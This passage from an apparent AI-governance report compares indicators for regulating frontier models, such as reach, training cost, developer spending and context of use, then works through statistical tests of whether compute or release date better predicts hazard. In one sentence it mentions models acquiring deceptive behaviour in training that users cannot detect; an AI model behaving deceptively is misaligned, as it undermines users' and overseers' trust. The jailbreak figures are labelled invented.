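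Röttger and colleagues reject substitutes such as download counts, search volume and press coverage, because none of these shows how many people use a model in a given month. Surveys don't work well either, since most people know they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it. To limit the burden, only companies with thousands of users or more would report, and Röttger and colleagues expect there would be hundreds of them. The threshold for treating a model's reach as a source of systemic risk would probably be in the millions of users. Reporting could begin several months before the regulator set either threshold, because nobody yet has the data needed to choose them.

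Röttger and colleagues are concerned with harms that come from small effects on many people. A politically biased model may shift public debate, a model with gender or racial biases may reinforce prejudice, and one that favours American norms may make culture more uniform. A widely used model can also spread misinformation. These harms don't require frontier capability or a malicious user. Röttger and colleagues consider them less severe than harms from dangerous capabilities, but think they are almost certainly happening already.

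Reach is less informative about catastrophic misuse, where a single user may be enough. If each user independently has a probability p of being able and willing to cause a catastrophe with the model, then among n users

chance of at least one such user = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, an invented figure, the chance that at least one user is dangerous is 0.004% for forty users, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for 10 million. Going from 10 million users to 100 million would expose ten times as many people to a biased answer and increase the expected number of dangerous users, but barely change the chance of having at least one. The calculation assumes that dangerous people choose models at random, whereas they may prefer a little-known model with weak safeguards.

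Röttger and colleagues say that reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about widely used systems. If businesses and government agencies all relied on one model, an attack on it could make many of their systems fail at once, even if the model couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. Röttger and colleagues leave out models in critical settings such as healthcare and infrastructure, so their user counts would not measure this danger well. For example, a model running in a few hundred hospitals could matter more than one with a million casual users.

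User counts exist only after deployment, and they also miss some use. A developer that uses a powerful model only internally would report almost no users, and people who run downloaded weights would not be counted. The duties for systemic-risk models also may not suit widely used ones. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce political bias, although developers could add tests for bias to the risk reports they already have to write.

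### Training cost and revenue

Money comes at the start of the chain. For a model trained from scratch by one company, the cost of computation is simply

training cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

If the hourly price of equally fast chips halves, a $100 million threshold allows twice as much compute. Developers with cheap electricity or their own chips can also use more compute for the same money.

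CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* likewise treats high training costs as a convenient way to exempt smaller developers. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) disagree in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, arguing that small companies also need expensive models to compete and that it is often impossible to say what a model cost. They write for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups that such rules could affect.

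A model's cost depends on which spending is counted. Suppose company A spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that company B spent $40 million pre-training. A's model could count as costing $10 million or $50 million. Appenzeller and Perault's most extreme example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from its own model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the related research and development at both companies cost close to $1 billion, about a million times as much.

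They also estimate that as much as 90% of development costs come before the final run, in experiments, failed attempts and data preparation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could exploit narrow rules by leaving out much of this work. It proposes counting teacher models, data curation, and computation that a developer repeats or discards, but excluding openly available resources. This would give a more complete figure but require developers to track much more of their work.

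Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue, which companies already calculate and which shows whether they can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is a reasonable way to decide which companies can bear the burden of regulation, but a poor way to find hazardous models. A well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it has any customers, and a large retailer can have high revenue without training any models. Which companies are covered also depends heavily on the threshold, and legislators have proposed thresholds from $5 million to $100 billion.

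### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer, rather than the model, the main basis for regulation. As an illustration, they suggest covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Because this test includes planned spending, it covers a new company earlier than a revenue threshold would. Regulators also don't have to divide costs between models, since all of a company's experiments and failed runs count towards the same total.

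They argue in part that compute will become harder to define. If a deployed model keeps learning, a regulator must decide whether all the compute used to run it counts as training. If a developer uses a powerful model to discover a more efficient design, a new model built on that design might fall below the threshold only because of the first model's work. Companies and their spending change more slowly than training methods.

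They also argue that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its systems. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons could become dangerous when the developer combines it with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Many small models working together could be as dangerous as a single large one. A law that covers the whole company can deal with such cases without anyone having to decide whether a fine-tuned or updated model is legally new.

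Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Pharmaceutical regulation instead focuses on individual products because a drug's risk seldom changes after manufacture. Basing a law directly on dangerous properties would also give developers a reason not to look for them.

A spending threshold is useful only if spending corresponds to hazard. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $70 million. Even if a company spent ten times that in total, its $700 million would fall below the $1 billion threshold. Transformer argues that spending tracks performance less well than compute does, though it gives no data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators can track frontier companies because scaling requires scarce chips and energy.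 If small teams could reach the frontier without that scale, spending thresholds would miss them for much the same reason as compute thresholds would.

Companies might also split up to avoid the rules. If a developer spending $1.4 billion divided itself into two subsidiaries spending $700 million each, neither would be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already combine related companies in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious with so few frontier developers. This is a good answer for subsidiaries under common control, but a genuine spin-off is harder to cover. Former employees could start an independent company with new investors and a copy of the same hazardous model, but without the parent's spending.

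Open weights cause a similar problem, because a person can modify a capable model for very little money. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They have no good solution for that case, though they think society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Open-weight models lag the frontier by about four to seven months, so this limitation could matter soon after frontier models become dangerous.

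They also discuss combining spending with compute. Suppose a new company spends $300 million and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A law covering developers that pass 10²⁶ FLOP or spend $1 billion would include it, while a law requiring both would not. The "or" version is less likely to miss hazardous models, but it covers more companies.

Lawfare describes a more recent proposal, under consideration in the US executive branch, for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that its rules would stifle development. The organisation would still need an indicator to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

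### Training data and context of use

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that regulators should look mainly at what a model is for and whether its training data suits that purpose. For example, a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may give unreliable results when a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa uses it. A small model in a sensitive setting can also do more damage than a large one in a research laboratory.

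Frazier and Reddie would have developers disclose which subjects the data covers, where it came from, how they selected it and how recent it is, along with standard measures of bias. An industry body or a government institute could then rate the model for particular uses. Ratings might expire sooner in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that disclosure could expose trade secrets. They would still use high compute as a reason for closer scrutiny.

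Frazier and Reddie's approach suits errors and bias in ordinary use. It can also help with severe hazards, since virology papers in the training data may be what allows a model to assist with a pathogen. But a general-purpose model learns from such a wide range of material that a list of topics may not help much in predicting what it can do. Frazier and Reddie also argue that later training can't fully correct problems from pre-training. That may be true of bias, but later training can add major capabilities. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics without any change to its pre-training data.

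Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that countries can regulate AI applications and have begun to, but that rules on frontier development face basic limits, including the difficulty of verifying compliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can be more burdensome because they cover far more people. Under a proposed Texas law, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't usually detect or correct deceptive behaviour that a model acquired in training. Context of use is a sensible basis for rules on hiring or medical software, but regulators can't use it to decide which new models to test for dangerous capabilities.

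### The indicators compared

The table rates each indicator on the qualities from the first section. The ratings are judgements, so a one-step difference isn't enough reason to choose one indicator over another. "Tracks hazard" refers to severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; for bias and misinformation, reach and context of use would rate much higher. Under "Available early", good means before training, fair means before release and poor means only after release. Compute rates only fair on resistance to gaming because of the exceptions for synthetic data and teacher models.

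| Indicator | Tracks hazard | Available early | Outsiders can verify | Hard to game | Cheap to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and algorithm | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Number of parameters | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Training data | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Training compute | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Effective compute | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
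| Loss | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Inference compute | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Capability index | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Time horizon | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Release date | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Good |
| Model age | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Reach | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
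| Context of use | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Training cost | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Research and development spending | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Revenue | Poor | Good for established companies, poor for new ones | Good | Fair | Good |
| Risk estimates | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Recorded incidents | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |

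## Comparing compute and release date as predictors

Training compute and release date both got a "fair" rating for tracking hazard. Looking up a date is much easier than counting operations, so if the two predict hazard equally well, a regulator might reasonably prefer the date. To test whether they do, researchers need models with known compute, known release dates and a measured outcome. The main difficulty is that newer frontier models usually also use more compute, so an outcome that rises with one indicator tends to rise with the other.

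### Correlation, regression and held-out prediction

The simplest comparison is to correlate each indicator with the outcome. Compute should be on a log scale, because a tenfold increase has a roughly similar effect at different scales. Suppose that in a sample of 60 models, hazard correlates at 0.80 with log compute and at 0.75 with release date, and that the two indicators correlate with each other at 0.90 (all invented figures). Compute's correlation is slightly higher, but a gap of at least 0.05 would appear in about one such sample in six even if the two indicators were equally good.

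A regression with both predictors shows whether each adds anything to the other:

hazard = a + b_C × log compute + b_D × release date + error

Here b_C is the expected difference in hazard between two models with the same release date when one has a unit more log compute. If every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the weights follow from the three correlations:

b_C = (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.66

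b_D = (0.75 − 0.90 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.16

Compute seems four times as important as release date, but the weights would have swapped if compute's correlation with hazard had been 0.75 and the date's had been 0.80. Compute alone explains 64% of the variation in hazard, and the two indicators together explain 64.5%, so adding the date hardly improves the prediction.

Researchers can also fit the relationship on some models and predict the outcome for others. If they split the models at random, they may fit on one model and test on a lightly modified copy of it, which makes any predictor look good. Holding out the newest models is a harder test and is closer to the regulator's task.

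Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran this harder test on 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each later group's scores on six general benchmarks using a curve fitted to all the groups before it. The table gives the typical error, with benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

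| Test | Error with compute | Error with release date |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.102 | 0.146 |
| Frontier models, predicted directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Frontier models, predicted through a general capability score | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Frontier models, predicted through users' ratings | 0.197 | 0.095 |

Compute predicted better than release date across all models. This is expected, because models as different as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano can share a release date. Release date predicted better for frontier models when Pimpale and colleagues used it to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark. This is also expected, since a model that sets a new record comes out after the previous record holder.

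The frontier results are weaker evidence than the result for all models, because there were few frontier models and Pimpale and colleagues defined the frontier separately for each indicator. A model was on the compute frontier if no model with less compute scored higher, and on the date frontier if no earlier model scored higher. The two errors may therefore have been calculated on different sets of models. Still, the results suggest that compute is more useful for deciding which of this year's models to examine, while release date is more useful for forecasting when the best models will reach a given level.

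Pimpale and colleagues used release date to forecast that the best systems would score 87% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The forecast was fairly close, since the best score Epoch AI listed in November 2026 was 83%.

### Why the weights are hard to separate

When two predictors are closely correlated, a regression can't estimate their separate weights precisely. The variance inflation factor measures the damage. With two predictors whose correlation is r, it is

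VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

If training compute and release date have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The standard error is √5.3 ≈ 2.3 times as large, and researchers would need 5.3 times as many models to recover the lost precision.

| Correlation between compute and date | Variance inflation factor | Increase in standard error |
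|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3-fold |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2-fold |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1-fold |

If the correlation between release date and log compute is 0.9, release date accounts for 81% of the variation in log compute. Only the remaining 19% helps to estimate the separate weight of compute, and it comes from models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their release date.

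The regression estimates the sum of the two weights much more precisely than the difference between them. With 58 models, a correlation of 0.9 between the predictors, and an outcome that varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval is about ±0.13 for the sum and ±0.6 for the difference. Researchers could be confident that the weights add up to about 0.8 without knowing whether they are 0.4 and 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.2.

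How the weight of 0.8 is split between compute and release date hardly matters for predicting models that follow the usual pattern, but it matters a lot for a new model that used little compute. If all the weight belongs to compute, that model is probably less hazardous than its contemporaries. If it all belongs to date, the model is probably just as hazardous. A compute threshold exempts such models, so a regulator who relies on one needs to know the separate weights.

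### How errors in compute favour release date

Release dates are known almost exactly, but outsiders often have to guess a model's training compute. Because of this difference, a regression can give release date a large weight even if the date itself has no effect.

Suppose compute alone causes hazard, so that H = C, where C is log compute. C and release date D both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Researchers can't observe C. They have an estimate, X = C + e, whose error e has a variance of 0.2 and is unrelated to C and D. This gives

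- variance of X = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2
- covariance of X and D = 0.9
- covariance of X and H = 1
- covariance of D and H = 0.9

The least-squares weights have to satisfy two equations:

1.2 × b_X + 0.9 × b_D = 1

0.9 × b_X + 1.0 × b_D = 0.9

The lower equation gives b_D = 0.9 − 0.9 × b_X. Substituting this into the upper equation gives 0.39 × b_X = 0.19, so b_X ≈ 0.49 and b_D ≈ 0.46. Compute and date appear almost equally important, even though date has no effect.

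The error has this effect even though it makes up only a sixth of the variance of X. Once the regression accounts for date, only 0.19 of the variance in true compute is left, slightly less than the error variance of 0.2. Date then serves as a second, cleaner measurement of compute. Adding more models doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

An error of this size is realistic. If log compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, an error variance of 0.2 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 10^√0.2 ≈ 2.8, close to the earlier estimate of 2.7 for an outsider who has to guess both the parameter and token counts. With an error of only a factor of 1.4, the average gap between model-based and hardware-based estimates, the weights would be about 0.90 and 0.09, so good compute records would remove most of the problem.

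Researchers who know the error variance can also correct for the error by subtracting that variance from the variance of X. This changes the 1.2 in the upper equation to 1.0 and gives weights of 1 and 0. But researchers seldom know the error variance, and the errors are not always random. If a data set counts only pre-training while developers do more and more reasoning training, its figures understate compute by more each year, and the regression attributes the effect of the missing compute to release date.

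### Release date, model age and calendar date

A regression can't estimate separate linear effects for release date, model age and the calendar date of a test, though all three could affect risk. Model age is the calendar date minus the release date, so any two of the three determine the third. Adding 5 to the weights of release date and age and subtracting 5 from the weight of calendar date leaves every prediction unchanged. The variance inflation factor is infinite, and collecting more data doesn't fix the problem.

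Suppose testers try the best known jailbreaks on two models every January, with these invented success rates:

| Model | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released January 2023 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Released January 2024 | – | 10% | 20% |

One explanation is that each year of age adds 10 points, perhaps because users gradually find a model's weak spots. Another is that attackers' general methods add 10 points every calendar year, while developers make each year's new models 10 points more resistant. Both explanations fit all five figures perfectly, so we can't tell from them whether developers have made a lot of progress on safeguards or none.

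Testers need evidence other than the dates to tell these explanations apart. They could retry the 2024 jailbreaks on the older model in 2026. If these still worked only 10% of the time, and the developer had not changed the model, the increase would have come from new jailbreaks. Testers could then check whether the new jailbreaks also work on other models. Sudden changes are easier to attribute than steady trends. If every model, whatever its age, became easier to break in the same month, the likely cause would be something that happened that month.

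### Regressions on benchmark scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from its log compute, its developer and which of three periods it was released in. They converted the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of score/(1 − score). Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Progress shared by all developers over time explained 3–10%, depending on the sample.

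The share of the variation in scores that a predictor explains depends on how much the predictor itself varies, which favors compute here. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, while release dates covered only two and a half years. Even so, moving from the first release period to the last raised scores as much as using 7.5 times more compute did.

The estimates also varied a lot between groups of models. The last column of the table converts the gain over time into the increase in compute that would have had the same effect.

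| Models | Number | Gain in log-odds from ten times the compute | Gain from first to last period | Gain over time as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, lower half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, upper half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | About 50 |

The gains over time in the two middle rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the high-compute models, which interest regulators most, release period had much more weight and compute much less. Some of this difference may be real, but errors in the compute figures would also produce it, and this group includes the closed models for which Mertens and colleagues had to use a website's estimates. They found much the same pattern when they repeated the main analysis without those estimates, but that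 doesn't show whether errors explain the result for the high-compute models.

Estimates of a single model's training compute can differ widely. Mertens and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 2.1 × 10²⁶, about a nineteenth as much. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, partly by comparing Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds between these models, and they estimated that compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole increase. With the lower compute figure and the same weight, compute would contribute about 1.9. It would still be the largest factor, but other factors could account for more of the increase.

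About 770 of the 809 models come from only 211 base models, so the 809 are not all separate cases. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, so their result may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar regression with their own capability scores as the outcome. They estimated that developers needed about 20 times less compute each year to reach the same capability, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The samples and outcomes differ, but attempts to separate two closely correlated causes typically produce disagreements this large. Ho and colleagues warn that the gains are hard to attribute because better algorithms and more compute probably arrived together.

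A regression on compute alone avoids the wide intervals, but it gives compute the credit for everything that improved at the same time. In a 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a writer combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found

log₁₀(task length) = 0.694 × log₁₀(compute) + constant

Ten times the compute therefore goes with tasks about five times as long (10^0.694 ≈ 5). Compute explained 73% of the variation. The fivefold increase includes an unknown amount of algorithmic progress. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks. Compute could account for a twofold increase and better methods for a 2.5-fold increase, or compute for fourfold and methods for 1.25-fold.

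The writer found a 3.2-fold increase using GPT models alone, but there were only four, and they also came out one after another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) later compared models within the same family, where training methods barely differ.

The forum writer was surprised that task length correlated better with release date than with compute. According to one reply to the post, this is partly because the time-horizon data included only frontier models. If developers had also trained efficient small models, and METR had tested them, the correlation with compute would probably have been stronger. This agrees with what Pimpale and colleagues found.

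### Benchmark scores after adjusting for size or date

Researchers can also remove an indicator's effect from benchmark scores and measure how much of the variation shared across benchmarks disappears. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores, called factors, that account for this shared variation. The main factor usually measures general capability.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this method to 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks. The main factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and was moderately related to the number of parameters (R² = 0.474). When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explained some of what the tasks had in common, but most of it remained.

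Kearns also hid each task in turn and tried to predict its highest fifth of scores. The mean squared error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.16 using estimates of capability from the other tasks. This supports using capability scores where they exist, but it doesn't help in choosing between compute and release date, because Kearns used neither. Kearns notes that the analysis is observational and can't show what causes capability.

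In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) adapted the method to release date. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

The main factor was closely related to release date (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the linear effect of date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the main factor's share of the common variation fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. With one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points.

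Among the 58 models with known training compute, the main factor's share fell by 16.5 points after adjustment for date alone and by 9.3 points after adjustment for both date and compute. Zhu concludes that compute adds little once the effect of date is removed, and that release date now plays the role that scale plays in older data.

The R² of 0.505 is good evidence that date and general capability go together on this leaderboard, though it leaves about half the variation unexplained. The evidence comparing date with compute is much weaker, because the main factor's share is a ratio, not a regression weight, and can rise even when an adjustment removes more variation. Suppose the main factor holds 6 of the 10 units of common variation left after adjusting for date, a share of 60%. If adjusting for compute as well removes 1 unit from the main factor and 1.5 from the others, the share rises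 to 5 / 7.5 ≈ 67%. Compute has then explained a quarter of the common variation that remained after adjusting for date, yet the share is closer to its unadjusted value than it was with date alone.

The change in the ratio can explain why the drop was smaller. Zhu suggests that the cause was overlap between date and compute, but overlap alone can't explain it, since adding a predictor to a regression never reduces the variation the regression accounts for in the data used to fit it. Zhu gives no intervals for the 58 models and did not adjust for compute alone. If adjusting for compute alone had also lowered the share by about 16 points, there would be no reason to prefer date. Any errors in the compute figures would also favour date.

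A more useful result for regulators is Zhu's finding that release timing and model scale together explained 46% of the variation in scores on held-out benchmarks of professional work, while a simple average of a model's other benchmark scores explained 77%. Once those other scores exist, they predict a model's score on another benchmark much better than release timing or model scale does.

### Outcomes closer to harm

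All these outcomes are benchmark scores or measures of task length, not measures of hazard. A brief search found no study that regresses a measured hazard on both training compute and release date.

*Safetywashing* includes a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Models trained with more compute tended to have more of this knowledge. (The paper reports a strong negative correlation because it reverses the scores, so a higher score means less dangerous knowledge.) But the benchmark tests only what a model knows, and the analysis doesn't compare compute with release date. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, from release date alone because the training compute of most frontier models was no longer public.

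Research on persuasion comes closest, because it measures an effect on people. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk about political issues, most of them with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.59 percentage points more opinion change (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The increase was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers post-trained identically, but only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models post-trained by their developers.

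Release date was not part of the analysis, but four of the models allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Opinion change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 |

Ranking the four models by release date correctly puts the older version of GPT-4o last in persuasiveness and the newer version first. Ranking them by compute can't separate the two versions, and it puts Grok-3 first, although Grok-3 was less persuasive than two models with less compute. Four models are very little evidence, but the two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed only in post-training, and in a direct comparison the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase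 in compute.

Release date would be a poor predictor in other cases. The researchers also took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9 without changing its training compute or release date. It was then at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, with about a fiftieth of the training compute.

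*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which used single written messages instead of conversations. The largest of the 24 models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The importance of compute can therefore depend on how a person uses the model, even within one type of harm. Persuasion is also not necessarily harmful, so these results measure an ability that could do harm, not harm itself.

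For cyberattacks, the nine models in AISI's comparison would be far too few to detect a difference between the weights of compute and release date, even with exact compute figures. Suppose the true weights differ by 0.4, and the outcome varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 0.5. If compute and date correlate at 0.9, researchers need about 245 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 49 if the correlation is 0.5. A regulator can choose models that lower the correlation, such as recent models trained with little compute and old ones trained with a lot, and test them all under the same conditions.

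## Testing whether an indicator is a cause or a proxy

If compute predicts hazard well, a regulator can use it to choose which models to test, even if compute merely accompanies whatever makes models hazardous. But a cap on compute reduces hazard only if using less compute makes models less hazardous.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute is associated with 10 more points on a hazard scale. If compute causes all 10 points, a cap that makes a developer train with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ lowers the model's hazard by 10 points. If 6 of the points instead come from the better data and researchers that high-spending developers also tend to have, the cap lowers hazard by only 4 points, because the capped developer keeps its data and researchers. Compute is equally useful for selecting hazardous models in both cases, and a regression of hazard on compute alone would give the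 same result.

### Confounders and mediators

The developer's wealth is a confounder in this example because it affects both compute and hazard. Release date stands in for several other confounders, because developers who train a model later have more chips available and know better methods. Capability is a mediator, a step through which compute affects hazard.

To estimate the total effect of compute on hazard, researchers should adjust for confounders but not for mediators such as capability. Suppose one unit of compute adds 0.8 units of capability, and one unit of capability adds 0.8 units of hazard. The total effect of compute is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and without confounders researchers can estimate it by regressing hazard on compute alone. If they add capability to the regression, the coefficient on compute falls to zero. They might conclude that compute doesn't matter, although cutting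 it by one unit would still reduce hazard by 0.64 units.

A regression can't show which variables are confounders and which are mediators, because that depends on what would happen if someone intervened. A compute cap would probably make developers train on less data, so the amount of data is partly a mediator. The cap would not reduce their skill at filtering data, so that skill is a confounder if the developers with the most compute are also the most skilled.

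### The screening-off test

If compute affects hazard only by making models more capable, a model's compute should give no further information about its hazard once its capability is known. Capability then screens off compute. Researchers can test this by fitting

hazard = a + b_K × capability + b_C × log compute + error

and checking whether b_C is close to zero. If every variable has a variance of 1,

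b_C = (r_CH − r_KH × r_CK) / (1 − r_CK²)

where r_CH is the correlation of compute with hazard, r_KH that of capability with hazard, and r_CK that of compute with capability. If r_KH and r_CK are both 0.8 and r_CH is 0.64, b_C is zero. If r_CH is 0.70, b_C is about 0.17, which suggests that compute also affects hazard in some other way. For example, larger models may memorise more rare facts about pathogens than their general scores reflect.

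A weight of zero doesn't prove that compute causes capability, though. Wealthy developers might buy many chips and also hire the people whose ideas make models capable, while the chips themselves contribute nothing. Compute would still have a weight of zero once capability was accounted for, but a compute cap would be useless. The test can only rule out links between compute and risk that bypass capability.

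Errors in the capability score can make compute seem to have a sizeable effect of its own when it has none, just as errors in compute favoured release date in the last section. If hazard equals capability, capability and compute correlate at 0.8, and the measured score has an error variance of 0.2, the same kind of calculation gives b_K ≈ 0.64 and b_C ≈ 0.29. Errors in the compute data can instead hide a real effect that doesn't pass through capability. If the true weights were 0.8 for capability and 0.2 for compute, the same error variance in log compute would shrink compute's estimated weight to 0.13.

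Researchers therefore need to know how reliable both measurements are before they interpret the test. They also need models with known compute, capability and hazard. The four models with results for complete attacks on CyScenarioBench are all closed, and their developers haven't published the models' training compute.

### Model families

Developers often release several sizes of a model that they trained with the same methods and much the same data. Differences in capability within such a family can't come from the developer or its algorithms, because these are the same for every model. Ho and colleagues used this to estimate the effect of compute in three families of Meta's open models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. They fitted

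capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units on their original scale, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is fairly direct evidence that compute is a cause of general capability.

When Ho and colleagues fitted a single line to all the models with compute estimates, k rose to 0.22 because it then also included gains from better algorithms. With this k, a tenfold cut in compute would lower capability by 0.51 units, or about 11 months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. With the k estimated from model families, the drop would be 0.39 units, or about eight months.

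The same equation gives the rate at which algorithms reduce the need for compute. Among frontier models, b rose by Δb = 0.297 a year. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with ln(compute) lower by Δb/k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of

exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

a year. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, modest differences between families produce very different rates.

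| Family | k | Δb per year | Annual fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Underestimating k increases Δb, because compute then explains less of the frontier's progress, and also reduces the number Δb is divided by. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it. If Meta had distilled the smaller models from the largest, they would be unusually capable for their compute and the estimate of k would be too low, but Ho and colleagues know of no such distillation. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no change to a 50-fold fall.

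Their simple regression on compute and release date, from the last section, gave a 20-fold fall (7 to 40). Its yearly gain was 0.37 units, which implies a k of 0.37 / ln 20 ≈ 0.12. Changing only k from 0.168 to 0.12 would raise the sixfold estimate to about 11-fold, and changing only the yearly gain would raise it to ninefold. Changing both gives 20-fold. Collinearity and noisy compute data can each lower the coefficient on compute and raise the one on date in this way.

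The family estimate is better in principle because it doesn't have to separate compute from date. However, it relies on 12 models from one company, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives the same k as the regression. The ranges overlap too much to say the regression is wrong. The single line with k = 0.22 gives only a 2.7-fold fall (range 1.1 to 6.5), so the choice of method changes the central estimate more than sevenfold.

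Comparing individual models is even riskier. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If we treated this as one month of algorithmic progress, we would conclude that algorithms become 5¹², or about 240 million, times more efficient each year.

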